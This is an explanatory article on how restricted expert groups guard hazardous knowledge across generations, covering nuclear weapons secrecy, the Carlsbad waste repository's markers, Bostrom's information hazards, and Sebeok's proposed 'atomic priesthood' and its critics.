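# Custodianship of hazardous knowledge and technology by restricted expert groups across generations

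## What does it mean to entrust hazardous knowledge to custodians?

Custodianship of hazardous knowledge is an arrangement in which a restricted group of people, the custodians, guard information, material or a technical capability that could do great harm, and appoint their successors. Governments have run arrangements of roughly this kind for nuclear weapons since the 1940s and for the smallpox virus since the disease's eradication. In the early 1980s the linguist Thomas Sebeok proposed one for nuclear waste, which he called an "atomic priesthood". More recently, developers of artificial intelligence have begun to restrict some of their models' capabilities to selected users.

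### Two cases with opposite needs

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, about 42 kilometres east of Carlsbad, New Mexico, is a repository cut into bedded salt 657 metres below the surface. It is for waste from the American nuclear weapons programme, most of it contaminated with elements heavier than uranium. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard for such sites covers 10,000 years and calls for "the most permanent markers, records, and other passive institutional controls practicable" to show where the waste is and why it is dangerous. Passive institutional controls are protections meant to work without staff, such as stone monuments, archives or land records.

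The agency worries mainly about someone drilling for water or minerals without knowing what lies below. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports on a panel that Sandia National Laboratories convened to design a warning for the site. The panel assumed that people who know what lies there, and what it can do to them, will leave it alone, which would make publicity the remedy. Its principles, as summarised by Sandia, include truthful and informative messages, several means of communication (language, pictures, scientific diagrams) and an international effort to preserve knowledge of repositories.

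A warhead design calls for the reverse. American law puts it in a category of its own. The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Restricted Data* gives the definition from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954: all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Because the category covers everything in these areas that officials have not declassified, a new idea about bomb design is secret from the moment it exists. The department's booklet for recognising unmarked secrets, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, says that Congress wanted firm government control because these weapons seemed uniquely destructive, and that the aim is to slow their spread.

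### Withholding and remembering

The warhead is a case of withholding, in which custodians keep outsiders from learning how to do something dangerous. The waste is a case of remembering, in which they keep a warning, or the skill to manage a danger, from being lost. Almost everything that helps with one task hurts the other, because a warning survives best in many copies and languages, in wording a stranger can follow, while a secret is best kept in a few locked-up copies, among people who have a reason to know it.

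A secret design can leak in an afternoon, and the leak cannot be undone, whereas a warning fades over generations, perhaps without anyone noticing. Later people with the right instruments might rediscover the danger, though with some harm to themselves.

Markers at the waste site could also help deliberate intruders, because a good marker would show them where the material is buried. The rule on markers deals with people who intrude by accident, but Trauth and colleagues note that an earlier panel, which Sandia had asked to imagine the societies that might live near the site, also considered some deliberate intrusions.

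Some custodians must keep documents secret while preserving the same documents for their successors. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), which designed the first atomic bombs, devoted the spring issue of its magazine *National Security Science* to knowledge, and the articles cover both secrecy and preservation. Classification staff review what employees write to keep protected information from unauthorised readers. The laboratory's archive, the National Security Research Center, holds tens of millions of items, and another team has made more than 100 video recordings of employees, many close to retirement, explaining their work.

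Custodians must keep knowledge both usable and restricted, and these jobs conflict in Terrier, a tool for searching a laboratory's eight decades of weapons documents. Its manager calculated that a human would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index them, so the laboratory used language models to produce summaries and keywords. Researchers can now search more than two million documents. The builders had to ensure that each user had both the clearance and the "need to know" for the files that a search might bring up, because a tool that makes the archive easier for a designer to search also makes it easier for a disloyal colleague.

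Custodians can also lose the knowledge they keep secret. Fogbank is a material in some American nuclear weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains them, will not comment on what it is or does. When the agency began a programme in 2000 to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead that needed Fogbank, it no longer knew how to make the material. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) concludes that the agency lost this knowledge because it had kept few records of the process when it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left.

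The agency spent $69 million on the resulting problems, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The agency did recover the skill, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, noted that it had announced successful production since spring 2008. GAO did not list secrecy among the causes of the loss, and sparse records would do damage in any factory. Still, secrecy can make a lost process harder to recover, because its owner can rarely relearn it from a competitor, a supplier or a textbook, as the owner of an ordinary process often can.

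### Four questions for any scheme

Custodianship schemes differ in what the custodians guard, whom they guard it from, who they are, and how long they must guard it. The differences are large enough that it is worth establishing all four before comparing any two schemes.

Custodians may be entrusted with a site, a material, a set of instructions, a skill or a working system, and each behaves differently in custody. A site stays where it is. Inspectors can weigh a material and notice when some has gone. A thief who copies a set of instructions leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn of the theft. People who have a skill take it with them when they leave. Outsiders can use a working system, such as an AI model that a company runs on its own computers, without possessing it.

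| | What is guarded | From whom | By whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste (Carlsbad) | A site and the material in it | People who might drill there unawares | The Department of Energy, then markers and records | 10,000 years under the federal standard |
| Nuclear weapons | Instructions, material and skill | Other states, and anyone without clearance and a need to know | Government laboratories and factories | No end date; until officials declassify |
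| Smallpox virus | Samples of live virus | Everyone outside the authorised laboratories | Two laboratories, one American and one Russian, under the World Health Organization | Until governments agree to destroy the samples |
| A restricted AI model | A working system, and the file of numerical parameters that makes it run | Thieves, and users whom the developer has not vetted | The company that built it | No fixed term |

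The design of a scheme depends, more than it may seem to, on who is being kept from the hazard. A driller who is unaware of the danger wants to avoid it and lacks only the facts, so custodians can treat him as an ally. A government that wants a bomb, however, will spend years and a great deal of money getting around whatever the custodians put in its way.

Only the waste has a fixed period in the last column, and it is about twice as long as writing has existed. The rule for the waste therefore relies more on markers and records than on active institutional controls, such as guards, monitoring and repairs, which last only as long as people keep doing the work. A body of custodians is an active control meant to last for generations, so it depends on each generation finding willing and competent people to take over. None of the four bodies in the table fits the full definition neatly. The staff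 at Los Alamos, for example, are employees of a contractor that works for a government department, and Congress could change their duties next year.

### How true information can do harm

Withholding knowledge makes sense only if the truth can be dangerous. The usual vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, however much damage it does. It also excludes the harm a dictator does by ordering an invasion, because the order works as a command.

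His typology sorts hazards in two ways, and the first is by how the information travels. Three of the modes matter most for custodians:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea with no detailed specification. The thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that the thing works can help nearly as much.
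- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. If a country talks constantly about its defences against viral attack, an adversary may conclude that viral weapons are an especially promising line of work.

Custody works better for some of these three kinds of hazard than for others. Data can be locked in a vault, but an idea that fits into one sentence is much harder to contain, and after a public demonstration there is little left to guard except the details. Custodians may make an attention hazard worse, because appointing them signals that the subject is worth stealing. Bostrom makes the related point that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea has great value.

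The remaining modes are subtler. People and firms copy a template, such as a bad role model or a rival's way of organising its work. People's actions signal something about them, and a vivid description can evoke a state of mind that a dry one would not.

Bostrom's second classification groups the harms by effect, under adversaries, social organisation and markets, irrationality and error, damage to valued states of mind and activities (such as a spoiled film ending), information technology systems, and technological development. Most of what custodians worry about falls under the first heading, as what he calls "enemy hazard", in which an opponent learns something and becomes a greater threat. The same heading includes a hazard to the custodians themselves, "knowing-too-much hazard", in which people become targets or objects of dislike because of what they know.

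Bostrom catalogued these harms without trying to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of open information. He says that anyone who wants to draw policy from the catalogue would first have to address those questions. Calling something an "information hazard" therefore does not settle whether anyone should keep it secret.

### Skill, dual use and the choice of successors

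Weapons designers can pass on data and ideas in writing, but not a good part of what they know. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie that separate explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be. People acquire it through practice and from one another.

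The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, badly underestimated how hard it would be to design one. They expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. According to two researchers' account in The Independent, Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised him against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had not foreseen.

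In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of nuclear weapons design that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them. The need for tacit knowledge hampers outsiders even when they have the documents, but custodians can also lose that knowledge while keeping every document. Los Alamos has the archive, yet it still puts a small group of its theoretical and computational staff through a three-year course in weapons science, for up to 20 hours a week.

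Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. One illustration is an experiment Bostrom gives as an example of an idea hazard, in which bacteria grow across a gradient of antibiotic until they evolve resistance. A doctor could learn from it how resistance arises, and a weapon-maker could use it to breed a germ that the drugs no longer stop. Custodians who restrict access to such results therefore also restrict their benefits.

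In co-optation, the existing members of a body choose its new members, as when the fellows of a college elect the next fellow. Sebeok's commission would have renewed its membership this way. Ordinary hiring by a government laboratory is different because people outside the expert group control the budget, clearances and senior appointments.

Custodians face problems of secrecy, legitimacy and succession in nearly every scheme. Secrecy raises the questions of whether a group can keep something hidden for as long as it stays dangerous, and what burdens that places on the group and everyone else. Legitimacy concerns what right a few people have to decide what the rest may know or do, and who can overrule them. Succession concerns who will replace the custodians, and whether the replacements will know enough and care enough to carry on. Succession is already a staffing issue at Los Alamos, where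 more than half of the staff have worked for fewer than five years, according to Brian Albright, one of its senior physicists.

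## What was the atomic priesthood meant to do?

The argument for long-lived nuclear custodians grew out of an argument about energy supply. In his 1972 *Science* paper *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, wrote that "we nuclear people" had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered almost unlimited energy from breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they burn. In return they asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that society had little experience of providing.

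Weinberg expected little trouble from nuclear waste as long as intelligent people were always there to deal with unforeseen problems. Burying the waste in salt would reduce this work, though someone might still have to stop later generations from drilling into it. In the same article, he mentioned a "military priesthood" that guards against the inadvertent use of nuclear weapons, but he didn't associate the phrase with legends or rituals.

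### Permanent sites

Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, gave a clearer account of the institutions he wanted, arguing that a nuclear energy system needs "a sort of immortality". His model was the Dutch dikes, which dedicated professionals had maintained for about 1,000 years. He thought that Europe's cathedrals and universities and Asia's Buddhist temples each drew strength from a "virtually hallowed site" with imposing buildings. He proposed dedicating a small number of sites to nuclear power in perpetuity, much as a country sets aside national parks. He knew that nobody could guarantee that they would last, and recalled that Hitler had expected his Reich to last 1,000 years.

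In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, Weinberg wrote that the United States might one day have 1,000 breeder reactors, divided evenly among 100 sites of 40 square miles each. With another 1,000 square miles for waste, the system would take up 5,000 square miles, roughly the area of Connecticut.

Weinberg wanted special staff partly because meltdowns would become more frequent as the number of reactors grew. A well-known safety study had estimated the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The owner of a single reactor could accept that risk, but 10,000 reactors would have a meltdown every two years on average. Weinberg thought better engineering would lower the risk, and he also wanted a more professional workforce, tighter security and operating companies that would outlive their reactors. Perhaps 200,000 people would work under something like wartime security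 so that the rest of the country could keep its freedoms.

Everyone would know where these custodians worked and why, and selling electricity would give each generation a practical reason to train the next. Retiring a reactor would require little more than locking the door, because the site would stay in use and people would teach their successors to leave the old buildings alone. Canada already had a similar arrangement, with about 90 per cent of its nuclear power coming from two large sites. It would be harder to achieve in the United States, which had some 300 generating companies.

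The weak point is the assumption that the work never stops. Weinberg argued that many objections about waste become "nonproblems" once one concedes that the system is permanent and that people who can handle radioactivity will always be around. But this assumes the point in dispute, since an objector doubts that such people will always be there.

By the 1990s the bargain's energy benefit also looked weaker. Weinberg (1996), in *社会制度と原子力(その2)*, the Japanese translation of his sequel to the *Science* article, noted that orders for new American reactors had stopped after 1976. Breeders worked, but they cost too much to build to compete with ordinary reactors while uranium stayed cheap. Weinberg's bargain still carries the duty to look after existing waste, however much energy nuclear power provides.

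### Who thought of a priesthood?

Accounts of the atomic priesthood disagree about who invented it. The Atomic Priesthood Project, an art project about the care of nuclear waste, credits Thomas Sebeok and Weinberg jointly. The science fiction magazine Reactor points out that Isaac Asimov and Walter M. Miller Jr. had depicted the scenario in novels decades before Sebeok proposed it. Sebeok himself cited Arsen Darnay, a much less famous science fiction writer.

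In Asimov's *Foundation* (1951), priests run nuclear technology for planets whose people take it for magic, but they have no waste to guard. Weinberg argued for durable institutions and used the word "priesthood" for people who control weapons. Darnay seems to have been the one who connected the word with waste. In his 1976 story *Aspic's Mystery*, old documents call for a new kind of priesthood to watch over the waste, as medieval monks watched over written history. Sebeok recommended the idea to an official body as a real proposal and gave the priests a system of messages to maintain.

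### Why messages decay

Sebeok worked in semiotics, the study of signs and communication. In 1981 the engineering company Bechtel hired him to advise the Human Interference Task Force, which was to report, through the Department of Energy, on how to keep people from disturbing deep repositories for high-level waste. He presented his ideas in a lecture in New York that November and published them as his personal views in *Pandora's Box* (Sebeok, 1982). A technical report, *Communication Measures to Bridge Ten Millennia*, followed in 1984. That October, *Harper's* published Sebeok's *Nuclear legends* (1984), which brought the idea to general readers.

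He set aside engineering and cost and asked only how to prevent interference during the first 10,000 years after a repository closes. He called that limit arbitrary because some of the material stays radioactive for far longer.

Sebeok expected any single message to become unreliable and then unreadable over such a period. Modern readers find Middle English difficult and have to learn Old English like a foreign language. Gestures and symbols depend on convention too. A ring of thumb and forefinger means "OK" in the United States, "money" in Japan and "worthless" in the south of France. Sebeok also appealed to the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in an isolated system does not decrease. This argument adds little, because a text that people keep copying and translating is not an isolated system.

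His remedy for errors was redundancy, which means sending more than the bare minimum so that a reader can correct them. Information theory defines redundancy as 1 − H/Hmax, where H is the entropy of a source of messages, roughly how unpredictable each new symbol is, and Hmax is the highest entropy the source could have with the same symbols. If every letter were equally likely and independent of the letters before it, redundancy would be zero and no reader could detect a misprint. English has enough redundancy that a reader can correct "radioactve wste" without asking the writer, which matters at a repository because the writers will be long dead.

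Sebeok wanted the builders to use every kind of sign and every channel they could, with words, pictures and abstract symbols reinforcing one another. A marker might hold a tiny box of radioactive waste as a sample of what lay below. He also considered making the site stink, as a provisional deterrent to casual explorers.

Redundancy works best when different copies develop errors in different places. It helps less when one change affects them all. A thousand inscriptions in English, for example, will become unreadable at about the same time, so someone has to translate them before then.

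### The relay system

Sebeok therefore proposed a relay system instead of one message for the whole 10,000 years. It divides the period into shorter stretches that people can more or less foresee. The first message at the site would be only for its writers' children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, so it could use modern English and familiar pictures. The writers would add a "metamessage", or message about the message, asking readers to renew the warning in whatever form worked best in their own time and to pass on the same request. Archives with fuller scientific information would carry similar instructions for later archivists to update that information as knowledge improved.

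He found an everyday metamessage in the 1981 telephone directory for Durham, North Carolina. A telephone company's advertisement warned readers not to dig where cables might be buried and gave a free number they could call to locate them.

Sebeok was inconsistent about how often the renewal should happen. He treated 10,000 years as about 300 generations, which makes three generations about 100 years. Yet he asked for the first renewal after roughly 250 years and the next at 500. The 10,000 years would contain 100 periods if renewal happened once a century, but only 40 if it happened every 250 years.

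The figures can be reconciled if three generations is the audience the writers have in mind and 250 years is the deadline for rewriting the text. English from the 1770s is still readable, so the longer gap is not absurd. But Sebeok did not explain the figures that way, and the interval between renewals affects how the scheme might fail. Frequent renewals give people more chances to neglect the job or make a mistake, while a long gap lets the language drift further and the habit of renewal die out.

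### The false trail and the commission

Sebeok admitted that the relay system has an obvious disadvantage, since nobody can guarantee that later generations will obey earlier ones. The atomic priesthood was meant to make sure that they did.

Sebeok proposed inventing a legend and an annual ritual to keep it alive. Together they would lay a "false trail", so that outsiders would avoid the site because of "accumulated superstition" without learning the scientific reason. A legend has the advantage of not being tied to one place or language. Sebeok expected the story to vary a little from year to year, and its original purpose to weaken as it moved between peoples.

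The truth would be known only to a commission of physicists, experts in radiation sickness, anthropologists, linguists, psychologists and semioticians, with administrators as needed. He called the atomic priesthood "merely a colorful term for a self-perpetuating, government-independent committee".

The commission would also make sure that each generation followed the instruction to renew the warning, on legal grounds if possible and otherwise on moral ones. Its members might add a veiled threat that anyone who ignored the instruction would suffer "supernatural retribution". Sebeok let them use any means of enforcement they had, including folklore, but he did not say who would pay them or what they should do if a government refused to cooperate.

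The commission thus had to preserve the facts about the site while keeping them from everyone else, even though people who might drill there by accident need those facts. The plan also contradicts itself, because a plain English warning at the site would tell any reader what the commission was trying to hide. Perhaps Sebeok saw the legend as one more backup, for people who could not read the warning or would never see it. If so, the legend might help, but keeping the facts secret would still add nothing.

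The Task Force did not adopt the priesthood. Its final report, *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities* (1984), dealt with protecting messages against loss, destruction and major changes in language and society. The Task Force also developed a universal symbol for buried biohazardous waste. Sebeok's printed lecture had included a version of the symbol, a trefoil inside a downward arrow on a yellow triangle. The Task Force wanted it on the country's thousands of non-radioactive waste sites as well, so that it would be more likely to survive changes of language. An Environmental Protection Agency document, *EPA Passive Institutional Controls*, records the Task Force's main conclusion, that long-term communication is the primary way to make intrusion less likely. Markers and archives can provide that communication without a secret or a legend.

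### Deceit, and an open alternative

In *"Atomic Priesthood" is Not Nuclear Guardianship*, the psychotherapist Susan Garfield (1994) objected above all to the scheme's dishonesty. She saw in it an unstated mistrust of human nature and contempt for the public, whom the experts would keep in ignorance for millennia. She warned that exclusive control of information can become a way of holding power over others. Her recent example was the Department of Energy, which was disclosing under Secretary Hazel O'Leary how officials had exposed unsuspecting people to radiation for secret medical research and weapons tests. That record made it hard to trust nuclear experts with permission to deceive the public.

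The best defence of the false trail is that in a later society without science, fear of a cursed place might stop people from digging when an explanation of radiation may not. However, a commission of physicists is unlikely to survive in a society that has lost physics, and where physicists do survive, they can explain the danger openly. The legend is most useful where a small group has kept its science and the people around it have not. Even there, someone who stops believing in the curse has no other reason to stay away.

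Garfield preferred the Nuclear Guardianship movement, which is associated with the American activist and Buddhist scholar Joanna Macy. The movement also wanted custodians, but it wanted everyone to be able to see their work. Trained guardians would monitor the waste, teach people about it and help them remember it, and a cultural tradition would grow up around the sites. Garfield thought the relay system, which she described as running on three generations, was Sebeok's most creative recommendation. She was happy to borrow it but wanted to separate it from the priesthood.

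Openness removes the objection about deceit, but guardians still need successors. Garfield conceded that such a service might be possible only in a civilisation that had faced up to the nuclear issue. She also rejected deep burial, which she associated with an attitude of "out of sight, out of mind". But if guardians keep waste within reach, a few decades of neglect could be dangerous, whereas a sealed repository still has several hundred metres of rock above it after the staff have gone.

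### Can anyone make a myth to order?

Garfield also quoted a conference in Oslo on the same problem. Its participants concluded that nobody can deliberately create a myth, and doubted that an artificial one would last long without some supporting evidence.

The folklore specialists Sebeok consulted knew of no precedent for his plan. The nearest thing they could suggest was the curses on the tombs of some Egyptian pharaohs, which had not kept out grave robbers. Sebeok conceded that the best way to start such a tradition was unclear. His favourite example of a durable legend, the story of Pandora, has lasted for more than two and a half thousand years, but it is about someone who opens a jar despite being forbidden to.

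Radiation does make people ill, so the legend could have evidence that the pharaohs' curses lacked, but only after someone had broken into the repository. While a repository works, it makes nobody ill, and people may hear the warning for centuries without seeing anything to support it. Even after a break-in, if the illness took years to develop, the victims might not connect it with the site.

Retelling could also distort the legend. Redundancy helps readers correct a damaged text because they know roughly what it should say, but a storyteller who does not know what a legend is for cannot tell a harmless change from a dangerous one. "Nobody may go near the hill" might become "only the brave may go near the hill", which makes a better story but no longer warns everyone away. The commission would have to keep correcting the legend without revealing why.

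### Heresy and forgetting

If the legend did take hold, the commission would be running something like a religion. Religions produce heretics and schisms, and the founders could not control what later believers made of the doctrine. Novelists had explored this problem before Sebeok wrote. Their books are useful thought experiments, but because novelists choose how their stories end, the books are not evidence of how often such bodies would fail.

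In *Foundation*, the senior priests know that their religion is a fraud, while the junior ones believe it. The deception becomes a tool of empire because whoever controls the priests controls the power supply of the planets that depend on them. The monks in Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1960) are sincere. About 600 years after a nuclear war, they are still copying scientific papers that none of them understands. One monk who discovers a "fallout survival shelter" doesn't know what fallout is and fears that one may be inside.

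The two novels suggest a dilemma for Sebeok's commission. Members who know the truth can use the legend to dominate everyone else, but if they come to believe the legend themselves, they may forget the truth.

Darnay went further and had his priests reverse their purpose. In *Aspic's Mystery*, the Priesthood of Plutonium worships the material and takes radiation sickness for a sign of its love. The order splits over whether it exists to protect the people, an idea the elderly narrator considers blasphemy. When he finds the founders' instructions to watch over the waste, he decides that "waste" must be a code word. He can read the surviving metamessage but cannot believe it is meant literally. Sebeok's relay system guards against words becoming unintelligible, but it offers less protection against readers who understand the words and reject their meaning.

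In Sebeok's defence, he explicitly proposed a committee. Specialists who kept their archives up to date could compare each new version of the warning with the science, and might notice the drift that Darnay's priests missed. Miller's monks also partly support his proposal. They preserved their documents through six centuries of a violent age, and later scholars could make some sense of them. But the monks lost the understanding behind the documents, which is also what documents fail to preserve in weapons design.

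Still, a committee without a creed would lack much of what made a priesthood attractive, because its members would have no sacred duty to keep them at the work. They would be motivated only by salaries and professional pride. Weinberg's reactor staff would have had the same motives, but they would also have had a power station to run.

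## How do nuclear waste programmes plan to be remembered?

American regulators also expect salaried staff to look after a closed repository, but rely on them for only a century. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Assurance requirements* (2006), part of its rule on nuclear waste disposal, oblige operators to maintain active institutional controls for as long as is practicable. But when an operator calculates how well a site will contain its waste over 10,000 years, it may not count any benefit from those controls after the first 100 years.

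### A hundred years of guards

At the repository near Carlsbad, the Department of Energy plans a fence, a perimeter road, warning signs, patrols and repairs. When EPA (1998) certified the site, members of the public objected that nobody could assume these measures would work perfectly for 100 years. EPA admitted that it couldn't be certain, but it accepted the assumption. Setting up to drill takes money, legal permission and a good deal of time, so it expected a patrol to notice a rig.

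The 100-year limit makes more sense as a rule about what operators can count towards a site's safety than as a forecast of how long guards will last. Without it, an operator could make a poor site pass by promising to guard it forever. As a forecast it is strange, since guards who do their job perfectly for a century are unlikely to disappear the year after.

That promise would be tempting, because people are the main threat to the site. According to EPA's *Passive Institutional Controls*, early calculations at Sandia showed that human intrusion was the most serious problem in showing that the site met the standard. A few careless boreholes greatly affect the calculated chance of a release. The standard requires that, over 10,000 years, the chance of releases above a set limit be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of releases above ten times that limit be no more than 1 in 1,000.

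The rule for the Carlsbad site, which FindLaw's *Passive institutional controls* (2025) reproduces, also lets EPA assume that markers and records make intrusion less likely for up to several hundred years, but not that they rule it out. DOE asked to assume a 99 per cent reduction over the first 700 years. EPA refused, partly because DOE had not put the question to a formal panel of experts, and partly because it thought the figure was too close to 100 per cent given the uncertainty at a site where companies exploit natural resources. EPA certified the repository anyway and left DOE free to make a better case later.

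### Why planners expect lapses

Two years later, the National Research Council judged active control more harshly in *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000). Its committee looked at 144 DOE waste sites, of which 109 were unlikely to become clean enough for unrestricted use. DOE intended to rely on land restrictions, monitoring and maintenance, in many cases indefinitely. The committee told planners to assume that many of these measures, and many of the physical barriers, would eventually fail.

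Monitoring can lapse for ordinary reasons. A long run without accidents makes a precaution look unnecessary, and managers who are short of money protect what they see as their core work, so monitoring a site where nothing has ever happened is easy to cut. More than 8,000 tankers had used the port of Valdez in Alaska without a catastrophe before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. By then, the National Research Council recounts, a third mate had control of the ship, and the coast guards on duty weren't watching the radar they still had after earlier budget cuts.

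Legislation offers limited protection, because no Congress can bind the next. Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act in 1982 after long negotiation, then made at least two major changes to it within ten years through last-minute amendments. One dropped the process for choosing a second repository and made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the preferred site for the first. The other ended Nevada's guaranteed federal money for its own research on Yucca Mountain.

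The land around a site also changes. In the 1990s, a fast-growing suburb of Las Vegas reached mines that their owners had abandoned only decades earlier, and the mines suddenly needed cleaning up.

The committee found cases in which vigilance had declined within a decade. It also found arrangements that had done better, over periods of up to 100 years, where incentives such as stable funding and effective public oversight suited the work. Its evidence applies most directly to contaminated soil and groundwater, where a lapse can hurt people fairly soon. A repository deep in salt can tolerate much more neglect, provided nobody drills into it.

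### Two teams design a warning

Sandia began its work on the drilling problem by having four teams of four experts describe societies that might exist near the site over the next 10,000 years (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991, *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*). EPA later excluded this kind of forecasting from the official calculation because it had found no acceptable method for predicting future societies, science or languages. DOE therefore has to assume that these stay as they were when it applied, and that only the climate, water and geology may change.

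The 1993 marker study followed. Its panel had to design the warning and estimate for Sandia National Laboratories how well it would work against different kinds of intrusion. The panel worked as two teams. Team A included an anthropologist, an archaeologist and an astronomer who searches for extraterrestrial intelligence. Sandia's list of Team B members includes Frank Drake, a pioneer of the same search, and the artist Jon Lomberg, who had helped design the records carried by the Voyager spacecraft. These were sensible choices, since the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and the design of the Voyager records both deal with readers who share no language with the writer.

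The panel agreed that the site must have some kind of marker, which was not certain beforehand. Trauth and colleagues also list among the panel's principles that the marker should be a system of many components, made of materials with little recycling value. Builders have long taken stone and metal from old monuments, so a marker made of valuable materials would probably be taken apart.

Another principle was to offer messages at several levels of complexity, so that a visitor who cannot follow the hardest one still learns something:

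- Level I conveys only that people made something here.
- Level II adds that it is dangerous.
- Level III explains what it is, who put it there, when and why.
- Level IV gives the technical detail, with maps, tables and diagrams.

The most contentious design question was how much the landscape itself could communicate. Team A believed it could communicate a great deal, and sketched fields of giant stone thorns and jagged banks of earth that it hoped would disturb people who couldn't read the inscriptions. The team meant the design to convey, among other things, that "this place is not a place of honor". But a later culture could find a field of stone thorns magnificent, so Sebeok's point about gestures and convention may well apply to architecture too.

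Planners could turn the experts' judgements into numbers. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* describes how Sandia's approach combined views on future societies with two probabilities, that the markers survive and that they deter a driller. In its simplest form, the calculation would be:

intrusion rate = drilling rate × (1 − S × D)

Here S is the chance that a marker survives to a given date, and D is the chance that a surviving marker stops a driller who would otherwise have gone ahead. As an invented example, if S were 80 per cent and D were 70 per cent, markers would prevent 56 per cent of intrusions. To reach the 99 per cent that DOE claimed, S and D would each have to be at least 99 per cent for seven centuries, so EPA had good reason to want more evidence.

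### A marker plan without a date

DOE's own design was plainer than Team A's thorns. According to EPA (1998), granite monuments would stand around the site boundary and around the area directly above the waste. A tall bank of earth would protect the inner monuments and a granite room engraved with information. Magnets and metal trefoils inside the bank would show up on a magnetic or radar survey, which a prospector would probably run before drilling.

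Two more information rooms would lie underground in case the first was lost. Small markers of granite, aluminium oxide and fired clay, buried at random, would carry a Level II warning. Someone who never saw the monuments might still dig up a marker.

The rule requires written records to be placed in the local, state, federal and international archives and land registries that people consult when they search for unexploited resources. DOE's *Permanent Markers Implementation Plan* (2004) adds another category, "awareness triggers".

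These plans are not final. Planners were still considering other designs and materials at the time of *The Revised WIPP Passive Institutional Controls Program* (2013). EPA confirmed in *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022) that DOE need not submit its schedule and plan for the markers until its last recertification application before the repository closes. DOE has to apply periodically, and EPA expects the next application by 26 November 2026.

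Waiting to build the monument is defensible, because materials may improve and it can't go up in the middle of a working site. But the people who thought hardest about the problem did so in the early 1990s, and few of them will be available to explain their reasoning to the builders. DOE has already lost the knowledge of how to make one material, Fogbank, after a much shorter gap.

### Do markers attract diggers?

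An old objection to marking a site with a monument is that it makes people curious. Nobody would dig in an empty patch of desert out of curiosity, but a ring of inscribed granite there looks like a tomb. Team A took this seriously and rejected simple "keep out" messages with frightening faces, because museums are full of guardian figures taken from burial sites. The looters had ignored the guardians because they knew the graves held valuables.

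One reply is that a marker can satisfy curiosity as well as arouse it. A tomb's guardian threatens visitors without revealing what is inside, whereas the information rooms would explain the contents in detail. The rooms would also be much easier to reach than the waste, since an archaeologist with a spade would find the buried rooms about 6 metres down and the waste is more than 100 times deeper.

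The stronger reply is that some people would come anyway, around Carlsbad for oil, gas or potash, and leaving the site unmarked would not stop them. Leaving a site unmarked could be wise where there are no resources, if one could be sure that nobody would ever want anything there, but that is hard to be sure of. As the National Research Council pointed out, 150 years earlier nobody had thought of drilling for oil.

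### Telling everyone

In 2010, a survey examined the needs of members of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body of the OECD group of industrialised democracies. Pescatore describes the survey in *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) across Generations*, which is also the name of the project the NEA then set up. Records are the documents, knowledge is the understanding needed to use them, and memory is a society's awareness that the site exists. Hotzel (2019), in *The OECD-NEA RK&M Initiative*, counted 21 participating organisations from 14 countries.

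*Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory across generations* (2011), by the NEA's waste committee, argues that programmes need to manage records, knowledge and memory actively from the start. This is difficult because a repository may operate for decades before it closes, and by then the engineers who chose the site will have retired and their files may be in formats that nobody can open.

The aim has changed since Sebeok's time. NEA's *Foundations and Guiding Principles for the Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory* observes that planners in the 1980s thought of memory only as a way to deter intrusion. The newer goal is to keep information for later generations, while technical staff and the wider society watch over the repository for as long as practicable. Planners now treat future people as decision-makers who might have good reasons to open the site and will need to know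 what they would find.

The Nuclear Energy Agency proposes combining several methods, including archives, markers, cultural heritage, regulations, international mechanisms and a planned transfer of responsibility after a repository closes. The methods complement one another, and some deliberately serve the same purpose. For example, a local tradition may survive if an archive burns, and the archive can be used to correct errors in the tradition. A single change is therefore less likely to make all of them fail at once.

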